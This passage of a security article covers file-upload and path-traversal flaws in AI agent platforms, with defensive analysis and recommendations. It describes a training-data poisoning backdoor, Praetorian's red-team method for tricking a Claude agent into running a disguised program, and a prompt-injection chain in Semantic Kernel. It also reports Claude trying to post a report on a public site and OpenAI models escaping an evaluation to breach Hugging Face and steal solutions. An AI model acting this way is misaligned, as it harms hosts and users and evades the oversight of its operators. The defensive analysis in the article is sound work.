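Platforms for building agents, including Langflow (CVE-2026-33309) and SuperAGI (CVE-2026-6615), have also had path traversal vulnerabilities. Microsoft added a path check to its agent toolkit, Semantic Kernel, after a similar problem. These platforms write files for many purposes, such as storing a user's documents or saving an agent's work, and each function that writes files needs the check.

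Programmers can know about the check and still leave it out in one place. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026) describes a case in MONAI, the broader medical-imaging toolkit from the same project as MONAI Label. MONAI already had a function for safely unpacking archives, and its other download functions used it. But one function, which fetched packages from a private Nvidia catalogue, unpacked them without checking the paths inside. An archive can contain file names with "../", so unpacking it can write files outside the intended folder, just as an upload can.

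MONAI Label's archive feature had a similar gap, in addition to the two in its image and label functions. A safer design sends every write through one storage function that always runs the check, much as n8n's patch did for content types.

### When the overwritten file is training data

A path traversal can do serious harm without running any of the attacker's code. Mitiga's *Planting false realities in the AI training pipeline*, last updated in February 2026, describes an incident the security firm investigated for a customer whose web portal let people upload documents for an AI system to summarise and analyse. The portal used the sender's file name to decide where to store each document in Amazon's S3 storage service. The attacker chose a name that led to the dataset the company used to train one of its own models, so the upload overwrote that dataset.

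The portal could do this because its account had permission to write to the storage that held the training data. The company had also set up its system to retrain the model whenever a file there changed, so the new file started a training job. The company later put the resulting model into service.

The attacker had changed the dataset in two ways. A small share of the records had wrong labels, which shifted the model's answers in selected cases without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. Other records paired a rare combination of values with an answer the attacker chose. After retraining, the attacker could submit that combination to the live model, which would return the chosen answer with high confidence. This is a backdoor, even though the company had written or chosen every program that ran.

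In both incidents, a training job triggered the attack. At the university, the job started a Python process that ran the attacker's file as code, whereas at Mitiga's customer it read the attacker's file as data, as intended. That makes the second attack harder to catch by examining the file. The dataset was presumably a well-formed table of the expected type, and a malware scanner would have found nothing in it. Monitoring for unexpected processes would not have helped either, because the only process involved was the company's usual training job.

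A path check would have stopped the attack at the portal. S3 addresses files by name and has no ordinary folders, so the equivalent check is whether the complete name begins with the prefix reserved for uploads, including its final slash. Mitiga also recommends allowing web applications to write only to temporary storage, which would have protected the dataset despite the flaw. It further recommends digitally signing approved datasets and verifying the signature before training, which would detect a file overwritten by an attacker who doesn't have the signing key.

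Mitiga also suggests monitoring the model for changes in its behaviour, but warns that such backdoors can survive it. Mitiga anonymised and generalised parts of the account to protect its customer, and gives no figures for how many records the attacker changed or how many decisions the model got wrong, so the report is better evidence of how such an attack works than of how much damage this one did.

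## Files renamed after they were checked

A file that passes a server's type check and is stored in the right folder can still become dangerous if somebody changes it afterwards. Renaming it is often enough, because many programs use a file's extension to decide how to treat it. In January 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in a WordPress plugin. The security firm Praetorian found a similar weakness in a desktop application, where an AI agent did the renaming.

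### An image that became a script

AI Engine, a plugin by Jordy Meow, connects WordPress sites to language models. Site owners use it to add chatbots, generate text and let AI agents work on the site. Its WordPress directory page, *AI Engine* (Meow, 2026), listed 100,000 active installations in May 2026.

The plugin lets users edit the details of files in the site's media library. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1400* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the function that saves these details accepted a new file name without checking the file type. An attacker could therefore upload an image and then rename it to a PHP file in the uploads folder. If the web server ran scripts from that folder, the attacker could run the file by requesting its address.

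For the attack to work, the uploaded image that INCIBE calls benign must also contain PHP code, for example in a comment field. The PHP interpreter runs any PHP code in a file and outputs the other bytes unchanged, so an ordinary photograph would do nothing useful as a PHP file. An image that contains code can still display normally and pass a check that it is an image. The code does nothing as long as the file name ends in an image extension and the server treats the file as a picture.

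The attacker needs an account with at least the Editor role. WordPress editors can publish and change other people's posts, but unlike administrators, they normally can't install plugins or alter the site's code. The flaw let editors, or anyone who had stolen an editor's password, run code that their role should not have allowed. Its severity score is 7.2 out of 10, well below those of the n8n and MONAI Label flaws, which needed no account. Unlike those two, it is classified as unrestricted file upload (CWE-434).

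The published records don't describe an agent using the flaw, but an agent with an editor's login could have sent the same two requests as a human attacker. According to Meow's page, agents can manage media files through the plugin's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Three days after the fix, version 3.3.4 added a tool that gives an agent a one-time address for uploading local files.

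*AI Engine* also explains why the plugin gives agents a fixed set of tools and won't let them run arbitrary PHP. Meow considers running arbitrary PHP unsafe on a live site and offers it only in a separate plugin for development sites. This restriction is sensible, but the renaming flaw shows how hard it is to maintain, because even renaming a file can make a server that runs PHP files execute an image as code.

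### The fix and a second upload flaw

Version 3.3.3 fixed the flaw on January 27, 2026. The changelog describes the change as "Prevent unsafe file renaming during metadata updates". WPScan's *AI Engine < 3.3.3* (2026) dates the public disclosure to the same day and credits a researcher called type5afe.

The developer had dealt with a related problem in November 2023, when Patchstack, a WordPress security firm, reported an upload flaw in AI Engine. The next day's release added a permission check and a check of the file's type and extension. Patchstack advised other programmers to check a file's name and extension before uploading it. That is good advice for the upload itself, but it doesn't cover a function that renames the file later.

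Version 3.3.3 also fixed CVE-2026-23802, another flaw that let an editor upload files of any type. Wordfence's *AI Engine* (2026) attributes this flaw to missing file type validation but doesn't name the function, so it's unclear how closely it resembled the renaming flaw. Wordfence published it on February 25, four weeks after the fix, so anyone who had upgraded in January because of the first flaw was already protected.

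Wordfence scores this second flaw 7.2, while CISA's assessment in Patchstack's *WordPress AI Engine plugin <= 3.3.2* (2026) gives it 9.1. CISA's score is higher, apparently because CISA assumes an attack would affect more than the plugin. Both scores account for the privileged login. As of March 9, CISA had recorded no exploitation.

### A text file that became a program

Praetorian tested a desktop application that connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to another company's asset management platform. Users could ask the agent how many tickets were open or tell it to update a record instead of clicking through dashboards. The agent worked in a sandbox. The client repeated its instructions to the model before each message and added fixed rules in code to prevent accidental disclosures. Those controls held up, and the testers looked for a way around them.

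To find one, they gave another instance of Claude a script for operating the application and let it talk to the agent. Claude tried hundreds of messages based on Praetorian's testing method, and patterns emerged after a couple of hours. The agent refused to list the files in a folder, run a shell command or write a shell script, but it would write and run a very simple test program and change existing files.

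The application accepted only text, images and CSV files (tables stored as text), and put them in the sandbox. It checked file types only at upload. The agent would then, on request, move an uploaded file, change or remove its extension, and give it permission to run as a program. Praetorian describes the combination as effectively an arbitrary file upload.

Getting the agent to run a harmful file was harder. It decoded and blocked disguised scripts, or refused them because it could not confirm that they were safe. It also refused programs that looked dangerous or that it could not understand. When the testers supplied a script that would run everything in a folder, the agent inspected each file first. They also tried replacing a harmless script with a harmful one after the agent had come to trust it, but the agent read the file again before every run.

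The testers finally succeeded by supplying a program with accompanying material that did not match it. The agent could not easily inspect the program, so it relied on the material, concluded that the program was harmless and ran it, which gave the testers a shell in the sandbox.

The shell ran as an ordinary user, not root, but it still exposed the instructions the application gave the model, the definitions of the agent's tools, the file used to build the sandbox and the server code that ran the integrations. Praetorian calls these the "crown jewels". The testers accessed no customer data, and the client has since fixed the vulnerability.

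### Praetorian's four recommendations

Praetorian advised the client not to treat the model's judgement as a security control, and made four recommendations:

1. Use the operating system to stop the agent from making uploaded files executable or running programs that did not come with the sandbox.
2. Check uploaded files by their contents as well as their extensions, and keep that check in force when a file is renamed.
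3. Add guardrails to the tools that can perform dangerous operations.
4. Restrict the sandbox's outbound network traffic, which Praetorian regards as a way to hinder an attacker after a break-in, not as a primary control.

Either of the first two would have stopped the program the testers used. The first is stronger because it applies to any compiled program, whatever the file looks like. But an interpreter in the sandbox, such as Python or PHP, could still run a script that has no execute permission.

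Under the second recommendation, a check that only distinguishes text from compiled programs would still let a script through, because a script is a text file and the application accepted text. The client would also have to decide whether users need to upload source code. For the third recommendation, one useful guardrail would be a renaming tool that cannot remove an uploaded file's extension.

### Whether a stronger model would be enough

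Opus 4.5's refusals blocked several of the testers' methods and made them prepare something more elaborate. The agent had a suitable rule, to run nothing it did not understand, but misapplied it by accepting outside material as proof of what the program did. A stronger model might notice that the material did not match the program, or insist on examining the program itself. Praetorian's test doesn't cover the several newer models Anthropic has released since.

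There are limits to what any model can establish by reading a file. Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in computer science, implies that no method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as delete a file. A model can refuse whatever it cannot verify, but it will then refuse many legitimate programs. A program can also download harmful instructions after it starts, in which case they aren't in the file the model reads.

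Attackers benefit from better models too. Praetorian's testers used one Claude to find weaknesses in another, and an attacker could repeat that search each time a new model is released. A stronger model would therefore probably make this attack harder but not impossible. An operating system rule avoids this problem because it only has to check whether a program was part of the original sandbox, which doesn't require understanding the program.

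### Identifying a file by its contents

Compiled programs on Linux usually use a format called ELF, and every ELF file begins with the same four bytes. The testers' program had them too, although its name ended in .txt when they uploaded it. A comparable file would look like this:

```
File name:    notes.txt
First bytes:  7f 45 4c 46
Meaning:      the value 7f, then the letters E, L and F
```

If a program is renamed as a text file, software that relies on the name will treat it as text. Renaming does not change the file's first four bytes, known as its magic bytes, so software can still identify it as a program by looking them up in a list of known formats. The Unix command "file", which Bell Labs introduced more than fifty years ago, identifies many formats this way.

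A file can have the right magic bytes for a format without being in that format. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Windows programs, which must start with the letters MZ. A note that starts with someone's initials, written as MZ, would have the same first two bytes. Checking for these bytes therefore works better for ruling the format out than for confirming it.

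Some formats share magic bytes. A modern Word document, an Android app and a packaged Java program are all ZIP archives, so their first bytes don't distinguish them. Plain text has no magic bytes, so a server that expects text has to check that the whole file consists of valid characters. An ELF program would almost certainly fail this check.

*Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (Nandan, Brautbar and Raff, 2026), a paper from the security firm CrowdStrike, describes magic bytes as unsuitable for security because attackers can easily modify them. How much this matters depends on the format. Linux will not start an ELF program whose magic bytes are missing, so removing them to pass the check also disables the program until someone restores them. Programs that read some other formats will skip unfamiliar bytes at the start of a file. Checking magic bytes is still a simple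 way to catch a mislabelled program such as Praetorian's, provided that the server doesn't rely on this check alone.

### Files that are valid in two formats

A polyglot file is valid in two or more formats at once. Examples are the image containing PHP code and the JPEG that was also a PHP archive, in the forum software my little forum. The file's bytes stay the same, and the program that opens it determines which format they are read as.

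Polyglots are possible because file formats leave room for extra material. An image format may allow comments of any length, or ignore whatever follows the end of the picture, while a ZIP reader looks for the archive's index near the end of the file. Somebody can therefore append an archive to an image and produce a file that opens in both an image viewer and a ZIP reader. A check that stops at the first format it recognises will correctly report an image but miss the archive.

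In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched public reports for real attacks that used such files. They found 15 attacks and 30 distinct files, most often disguised as images. In one attack, which the researchers link to the North Korean group Lazarus, a malicious Word document saved a picture to the victim's disk, changed its extension and opened it with a program that ran the script hidden inside. As with AI Engine, the extension changed after the file had arrived.

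Security products have often missed these files. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier test in which four commercial products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs. The products probably identified the files as images and never applied their checks for Java. When the team tested existing tools, the best score was about 93 percent for telling polyglots from ordinary files and about 84 percent for naming all the formats in a file. A classifier that the team trained scored above 99 percent on both tasks. But the team generated the training and test polyglots with the same tool, and they warn that the classifier may do worse on formats missing from its training data.

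For images, rebuilding the file is simpler than detecting a polyglot. The team wrote a tool that opens the picture and copies into a new file only what is needed to display it, leaving out metadata and anything before or after the image. The researchers checked the files by hand and confirmed that the tool had disarmed all 392 image polyglots in a random sample. They did not test ways of getting around it. They also recommend running the tool in isolation, because a malicious picture could exploit a flaw in the software that opens it.

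Rebuilding uploaded images would have removed PHP code from a comment field, making the AI Engine flaw harder to exploit. Rebuilding does not help with formats that are supposed to contain code. It also removes information that some users want to keep, such as when and where a photograph was taken.

### What learned classifiers add

Google's Magika identifies file types with a small neural network instead of handwritten patterns. The version that Fratantonio and colleagues describe reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, so it stays fast even on very large files. It then calculates a probability for each of 113 types and reports the most likely one, or a generic label such as "unknown" if none is above a minimum confidence level.

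The researchers compared it with older tools on 1.2 million files, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of files given a label that belong to that type, and recall is the share of files of that type that receive the label. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a tool needs to do well on both to score high. A tool with 99 percent precision and 50 percent recall would score only about 66 percent.

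Magika averaged 99 percent. Its advantage over the "file" command depended heavily on the type:

| File type | "file" command | Magika (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| ELF program | 100% | 100% |
| PNG image | 100% | 100% |
| Packaged Java program (JAR) | 64% | 98% |
| Python script | 94% | 99% |
| JavaScript | 81% | 99% |
| PowerShell script | 1% | 99% |

Magika would not have helped with Praetorian's mislabelled ELF program, because the older command already identifies such files reliably. Magika helps more with scripts, which usually have no magic bytes. In one of the researchers' examples, the older command recognised a line of JavaScript only after they removed the spaces around an equals sign. A server that accepts notes but not source code is much more likely to tell the two apart if it uses a classifier.

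Google has since expanded the tool to recognize more than 200 file types, adding several from AI work, including PyTorch models, according to its *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025). The project's page, *Magika*, reports average precision and recall of about 99 percent and a speed of about five milliseconds per file on a single processor. Google uses Magika to send files in Gmail and Drive to the appropriate security scanners, and it handles hundreds of billions of files a week.

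Magika is no longer the most accurate tool for text. In September 2026 Nandan and colleagues presented a classifier for source code and other text files that was about four times faster than Magika 1.0.1 and had an average F1 score 8 percent higher. The new classifier reads the first and last four kilobytes of a file, which is more than Magika reads, but it does not examine the middle of a long file.

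These scores come from ordinary files. The original Magika tests excluded files that antivirus programs had flagged as malicious, because such files are more likely to disguise their type. The researchers also note that Magika assigns each file a single type, and they did not test it on polyglots.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested Magika against deliberate evasion in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Changing 13 bytes in a malicious file made Magika misidentify it in 90 percent of cases, and the researchers got malware through Gmail's scanning in tests arranged with Google. Because Gmail used the same model that Google had published, they could prepare each file on their own copy. They then developed a stronger version that depends on keeping some details secret from attackers. An attacker with considerable resources fooled this version only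 20 percent of the time, even after changing 50 bytes. Google has deployed the stronger version in Gmail.

Nasr and colleagues don't expect to eliminate such evasion, but they aim to make it difficult enough that the classifier is no longer the weakest part of the system. A server should therefore treat a classifier's result as a reason to refuse a file, but not as proof that the file is safe to run.

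### Checking again after each change

The result of an upload check applies to a file with the contents, name and permissions it had when it was checked. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold. Someone can also reach the file through a function that never made the check, so the system needs a final check before it runs anything.

| Event | What may have changed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
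| Rename | The program that will open the file | The new extension against the upload allowlist, and the contents against the new extension |
| Permission change | Whether the system can start the file as a program | Whether the file came from an upload and, if so, refuse to make it executable |
| Edit | The bytes themselves | Everything in the original upload check |
| Execution | Any of the above | Whether the exact file is on a list of approved programs |

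In the AI Engine case, the check at rename would have blocked the change from an image extension to .php. The check has to include the new name, because a polyglot would have passed again if the plugin had only confirmed that the contents were still an image. In Praetorian's case, the same check would have blocked the removal of the .txt extension, because a file without an extension doesn't match a list that permits only text, image and CSV files. If the agent had found another way to rename the file, the check on permissions would have stopped it from making the program executable.

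To apply these rules, the system has to track which files came from uploads. A file's current folder is an unreliable record of this, since Praetorian's agent moved files out of the folder they arrived in. A list of approved programs is safer for the final check. The system can store each program's hash, a short value calculated from all its bytes, and refuse to run any file whose hash is not on the list. Editing a file changes its hash, but renaming or moving it doesn't. Scripts need the same check before an interpreter runs them, or an approved copy of Python could run an unapproved script.

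The agent must not be able to change the list or skip the check. A rule in the model's instructions can't guarantee this, but a check inside the renaming tool can if the tool is the only way to rename a file. If the agent can also run general shell commands, it can rename files without the tool, so the operating system has to enforce the rule, for example by blocking execution wherever uploads are stored.

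If a system checks a file and then opens it again to run it, an attacker may be able to replace it in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The usual remedy is to copy the file to a place that neither the agent nor the sender can write to, then check and run that copy. The design of the application that Praetorian tested for its client prevented the testers from swapping a file between the agent's inspection and the file's execution, which is partly why they needed a program that could pass the inspection.

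## A Semantic Kernel file-transfer function that the model could call

In February 2026, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-25592, a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building AI agents. The flaw gave the model a tool by mistake, whereas Praetorian's testers talked an agent into misusing tools that its developers meant it to have. The tool copied files from a cloud sandbox to the host, the machine running the agent, and the model could choose where each file went. Anyone who could get text in front of the model might therefore be able to plant a program on the host.

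### How a framework offers functions to a model

Microsoft's Semantic Kernel documentation page *What is a Plugin?* explains how the framework lets a model call functions. The framework sends the model a list of available functions along with the user's message. To call one, the model replies with the function's name and a value for each of its parameters. The framework runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then answers the user or calls another function.

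In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, a programmer adds a function to this list by writing a short marker, KernelFunction, above it in the code. Microsoft's *Diving into Function Calling and its JSON Schema in Semantic Kernel .NET* (2024) shows the next step. The framework finds every marked function, reads its name, parameters and their types, and turns them into a description for the model. For a function that saves a report, a simplified description might look like this:

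```
name:         Reports_SaveReport
description:  Saves the finished report
parameters:   title   (text, required)
              folder  (text, required)
```

This description specifies that "folder" must be text but doesn't limit which folder it names, so a system folder fits as well as a folder of reports.

The model then fills in the values. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user gives two dates in ordinary English and the model rewrites them in the format the function expects. However, the function cannot distinguish a value the user gave from one the agent read on a web page.

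In its documentation, Microsoft advises developers to import only the plugins (groups of functions) that their application needs, and cites OpenAI's recommendation of no more than 20 functions in a request. It gives cost and accuracy as reasons, because models choose less reliably from long lists. A short list also gives an attacker fewer functions to misuse.

### A helper function on the wrong list

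The flaw was in the SessionsPythonPlugin plugin, which lets an agent run Python code in a Microsoft cloud sandbox. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* describes the sandbox as a place to run potentially harmful code, including model-written code. Each session runs behind a Hyper-V boundary, the kind that separates virtual machines.

The plugin also has functions, which run on the host, for uploading data to the sandbox and downloading results. Microsoft (2026) explained that the download function, DownloadFileAsync, had accidentally been marked as a KernelFunction, so the framework let the model call it and choose where on the host to save the file. The function did not check the path before writing the file.

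The sandbox service forbids ".." in file names and paths, but only for files inside the sandbox. Downloading a file doesn't require giving the service the path where the host will save it, so the check on that path had to be in Semantic Kernel.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026), the US government's record, classifies it as path traversal. The function accepted a complete path to anywhere on the disk, so the attacker didn't need the usual "../" to get out of a folder.

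### From injected text to the next sign-in

Microsoft describes an attack in three steps:

1. Injected text makes the agent create a script inside the sandbox, using its normal tool for running code. The script can't affect the host from there.
2. More injected text makes the agent download the script to the Startup folder on the host, a Windows folder whose contents run when a user signs in.
3. Windows runs the script at the next sign-in.

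The download writes the script to disk, and the next sign-in runs it. The file left the sandbox through a function built for moving files out, so the sandbox's isolation never failed. Shutting down the agent after the second step would not stop the attack, because the script is already in place and an administrator who signed in to investigate could run it.

The attack works only if the agent's process has permission to write to the Startup folder. An agent on a personal computer often has this permission because it runs under the user's account, and the script runs when the user next signs in. On a server where nobody signs in, the script might never run. The attacker could then try to overwrite another file that the host executes, as the MONAI Label advisory describes.

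An application could contain the affected code without being vulnerable. Kentico (2026) found that its website software, Xperience, included the affected Semantic Kernel package but never used the plugin. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* includes a CISA assessment from February 9, three days after publication, that lists no exploitation.

### The upload function and the host's own files

The plugin's upload function, in both the .NET and Python versions, would copy any file on the host into the sandbox. An injected instruction could make the agent send a stored password or an SSH key (a file used to log in to other machines) this way.

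Copying a key into the sandbox doesn't run code on the host, and the attacker still has to get the key out, for instance over the sandbox's network connection or through an answer that repeats the file's contents. But an attacker who succeeds may be able to log in to another machine and run commands there.

A malware scan would find nothing harmful in an SSH key, as with the files stolen from n8n. The useful check is for the host to limit which folders the agent may send files from.

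The published advice differs on who needs to upgrade. Microsoft lists .NET versions before 1.71.0 as vulnerable to CVE-2026-25592, while OSV also lists Python versions before 1.39.3. A Python developer who read only Microsoft's instructions for this flaw could wrongly conclude that it didn't affect them. However, Microsoft tells many Python users to install version 1.39.4 because of another flaw, CVE-2026-26030, and that version fixes both.

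### What each part of the fix stops

Semantic Kernel's developers removed the marker from the download function, so the framework no longer offers that function to the model. They also added a canonical path check that allows downloads only to approved folders. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-25592*, uploads are now off until a developer turns on the EnableDangerousFileUploads setting and lists the folders from which the plugin may send files.

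| Part of the fix | What it would stop alone | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the download function from the model's list | The whole attack through the Startup folder | The upload flaw, and any developer's code that passes a path from the model to the download function |
| Checking the download path | Writing outside the approved folders, even if the model can call the function | Overwriting files inside those folders |
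| Turning uploads off by default | Copying host files into the sandbox, unless a developer turns uploads on | The download flaw |
| Checking the upload path | Copying files from outside the approved folders | Copying a sensitive file that somebody has left inside them |

Removing the marker is the most complete protection against the download attack, because injected text can't make the model call a function it hasn't been offered. The path check is still useful, because a developer might later wrap the function in a new tool and expose the same parameter again.

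The maintainers suggested a function invocation filter for teams that could not upgrade at once. Microsoft's *Announcing the GA Release of Filters for .NET and Python* (2024) describes filters as a way for developers to control how and when functions run. The filter would compare the local path with an allowlist before each transfer. Because it is ordinary code outside the model, injected text can't override the check.

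### The confused deputy

Security researchers call this kind of problem a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program that has it to act for them. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic example in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

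In the Semantic Kernel attack, the attacker does not have permission to write to the host, but the agent's process does. As with the compiler, the attacker only has to supply a file name.

A conventional program can often avoid this by checking whether the person who made a request has permission. This check is harder for an agent because the framework can't reliably determine whether the user's words or a stranger's led to a function call, and therefore whose permissions to look up.

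A better approach is to have the application, not the model, choose where a downloaded file is saved. Microsoft's documentation describes wrapping a function so that the application supplies any value the model "cannot or should not infer", such as the current user's identity. A developer could wrap the download function so that the model names a file in the sandbox and the application chooses the host folder and the new file name. Where the model has to supply a value, Microsoft advises developers to treat it as if an attacker had written it.

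Browser agents and MCP tools can also become confused deputies when they act through a user's accounts. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 come close to a harmful upload:

- The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in October 2025 that Claude could be induced to leak private data, as The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* recounts.
- In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents. A web page that an agent visited could reach an MCP connection on the agent's own machine and run code there. Microsoft fixed the problem during development, and the affected connection never appeared in a version on PyPI, the main library of Python packages.
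- Inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nobody had injected an instruction.

Rehberger's 2025 demonstration leaked data, the AutoGen Studio chain ran code without a file upload, and Anthropic's case would have exposed a report. None of them involved an agent uploading an attacker's file to another organisation's site and the file running there.

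### How often agents follow injected instructions

The Semantic Kernel attack fails at the first step if the model ignores the injected text, and models have become much better at ignoring it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes a mid-2026 conversation in which Anthropic's Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Measurements support some of this optimism, but the results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

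The security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 8,648 attempts (about 3.2 percent) succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 41 scenarios covered coding, using a computer and calling tools. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the competition, lists data theft and system compromise among the harms participants tried to cause.

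These rates count every attempt, including a participant's failed drafts. A real attacker can test drafts on their own copy of the agent and send only the version that works.

Repeated attempts also raise the attack success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a different Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten, and 63 percent with a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^k, or 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, probably because the model resists some attacks however often the attacker repeats them.

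Later models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios. Anthropic has since released newer models and describes one of them, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the Gray Swan benchmark.

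### Anthropic's benchmark of 720 attempts

The lowest published rates come from a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier reviews each action so that the user doesn't have to approve it. Auto mode also scans tool output for injected instructions.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios without showing them to Anthropic and ran each one ten times, for a total of 720 attempts. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, went through the same test.

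| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, no added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode. If the 0.09 percent average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The comparison with OpenAI is less current because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

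Zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't establish a success rate of zero. When no attempt succeeds, the upper limit on the rate, with 95 percent confidence, is about three divided by the number of independent trials. Ten runs of one scenario are not independent, so counting the 72 scenarios instead gives a limit of about 4 percent, compared with 0.4 percent if all 720 attempts were independent. The 4 percent limit applies only to attacks similar to those in the test.

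Trajectory Labs also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, before using them on the newer ones. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, explains why this matters. A static attack is fixed without reference to the model under test, whereas an adaptive attacker queries that model repeatedly and uses its responses to improve the attack. The paper's own adaptive testing failed because the attacking software got no useful signal, and the researchers did not count that failure as evidence of robustness.

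Rehberger later demonstrated an attack outside the benchmark's scenarios. He asked Claude Code in auto mode to summarise a web page, and text on the page led it to run his code. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that one variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger cautions that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. The results do show that a model can score zero on a benchmark and still fail most of the time against a particular attack. Anthropic closed his report as "Informative" and described auto mode as a convenience feature.

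*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) supports the same conclusion. In its attack, a group of AI agents share notes as they search for injections that work. The attack succeeded against even the most robust models tested. More capable models were better at coordinating the search.

### Human approval as an alternative

Microsoft's plugin documentation suggests that a person approve actions before an agent carries them out. Anthropic's data show that this safeguard can be weak when requests are frequent. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of them. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The share fell to about 5 percent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful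 than usual, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Auto mode did far better but still missed 11 percent of the same commands. In separate tests with synthetic attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Human approval probably works better for a few unusual actions, such as a first upload to a new site, than for every file an agent handles.

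### Why Microsoft doesn't count the model as a boundary

Microsoft concluded from the Semantic Kernel flaws that "AI models aren't security boundaries". A security boundary has to hold against somebody who can keep trying, and current models have failed to do so under adaptive attacks. Rehberger takes a similar view and recommends operating system isolation and limits on egress. Despite the zero result for auto mode, Anthropic says that the mode reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

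A model's resistance to injection still matters a great deal. An attacker who sends one injection to each of 10,000 agents would expect about 1,900 successes at a rate of 19 percent, and nine at 0.09 percent. Nine compromised machines could still be a serious incident, especially if one of them holds credentials for many others. Semantic Kernel also works with models from several companies, so its developers can't assume that every agent runs on the most resistant one. Removing the marker from the download function protects every agent equally, whichever model it uses.

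Microsoft recommends monitoring the host as well as the conversation to catch attacks that the model fails to stop. An agent process that suddenly opens a command line or writes a script into a Startup folder should trigger an alert, regardless of what the model was told.

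## The Hugging Face dataset that ran code on a processing worker

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Nobody had tricked them with injected text. Their benchmark asks agents to find and exploit software flaws, and Hugging Face believes the models broke in to steal the solutions.

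The agents got in by uploading datasets. Hugging Face's own software opened them and acted on what they contained, so the agents didn't need to write outside the upload folder, as in the MONAI Label attack, or rename a file after a check, as Praetorian's testers did.

### What a dataset host does with a submission

A dataset on Hugging Face is a collection of files. It can include a configuration that lists the data files and how they divide into splits, such as one for training a model and another for testing it. Visitors can browse the rows on the website without downloading the files. To produce this preview, a worker (a machine or process that handles background jobs) reads the configuration, loads the data files and returns rows through an API, an interface that other programs can query.

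In this attack, the agents uploaded a file and the preview job triggered its code. Because the worker exists to process uploads, the agents did not have to find a web address that would run the file or wait for a restart.

The preview also gave them a way to get data out, because it returned whatever the worker loaded as data in its rows. In the n8n case, most servers had no such route, which was the best argument against the worst-case interpretation.

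### A data file that refers to other files

HDF5 is a file format for large collections of numbers, such as satellite measurements or the weights of an AI model. An HDF5 file usually contains both the numbers and a description of them, including their names, types and dimensions. With a feature called external raw storage, the numbers can stay in a separate file, and the HDF5 file records where to find them. A laboratory might use this to describe a huge file from an instrument without copying it. In simplified form, the description might look like this:

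```
Dataset:    temperatures
Shape:      365 numbers
Stored in:  /data/station-7.raw
```

On the laboratory's computer, this path leads to the laboratory's measurements. If somebody uploads the HDF5 file to a website, the same path refers to a location on the disk of whichever machine opens the file.

*HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*, by the HDF Group, the non-profit that maintains the format, explains how the agents read the worker's files. They uploaded valid HDF5 files that named local files on the worker as the location of their data. The HDF5 library read those local files with the worker's permissions, and the service returned the bytes to the agents. One was the Linux file that exposes a process's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. The worker's variables included secrets and access tokens. The agents obtained these and the worker's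 source code without running any code of their own.

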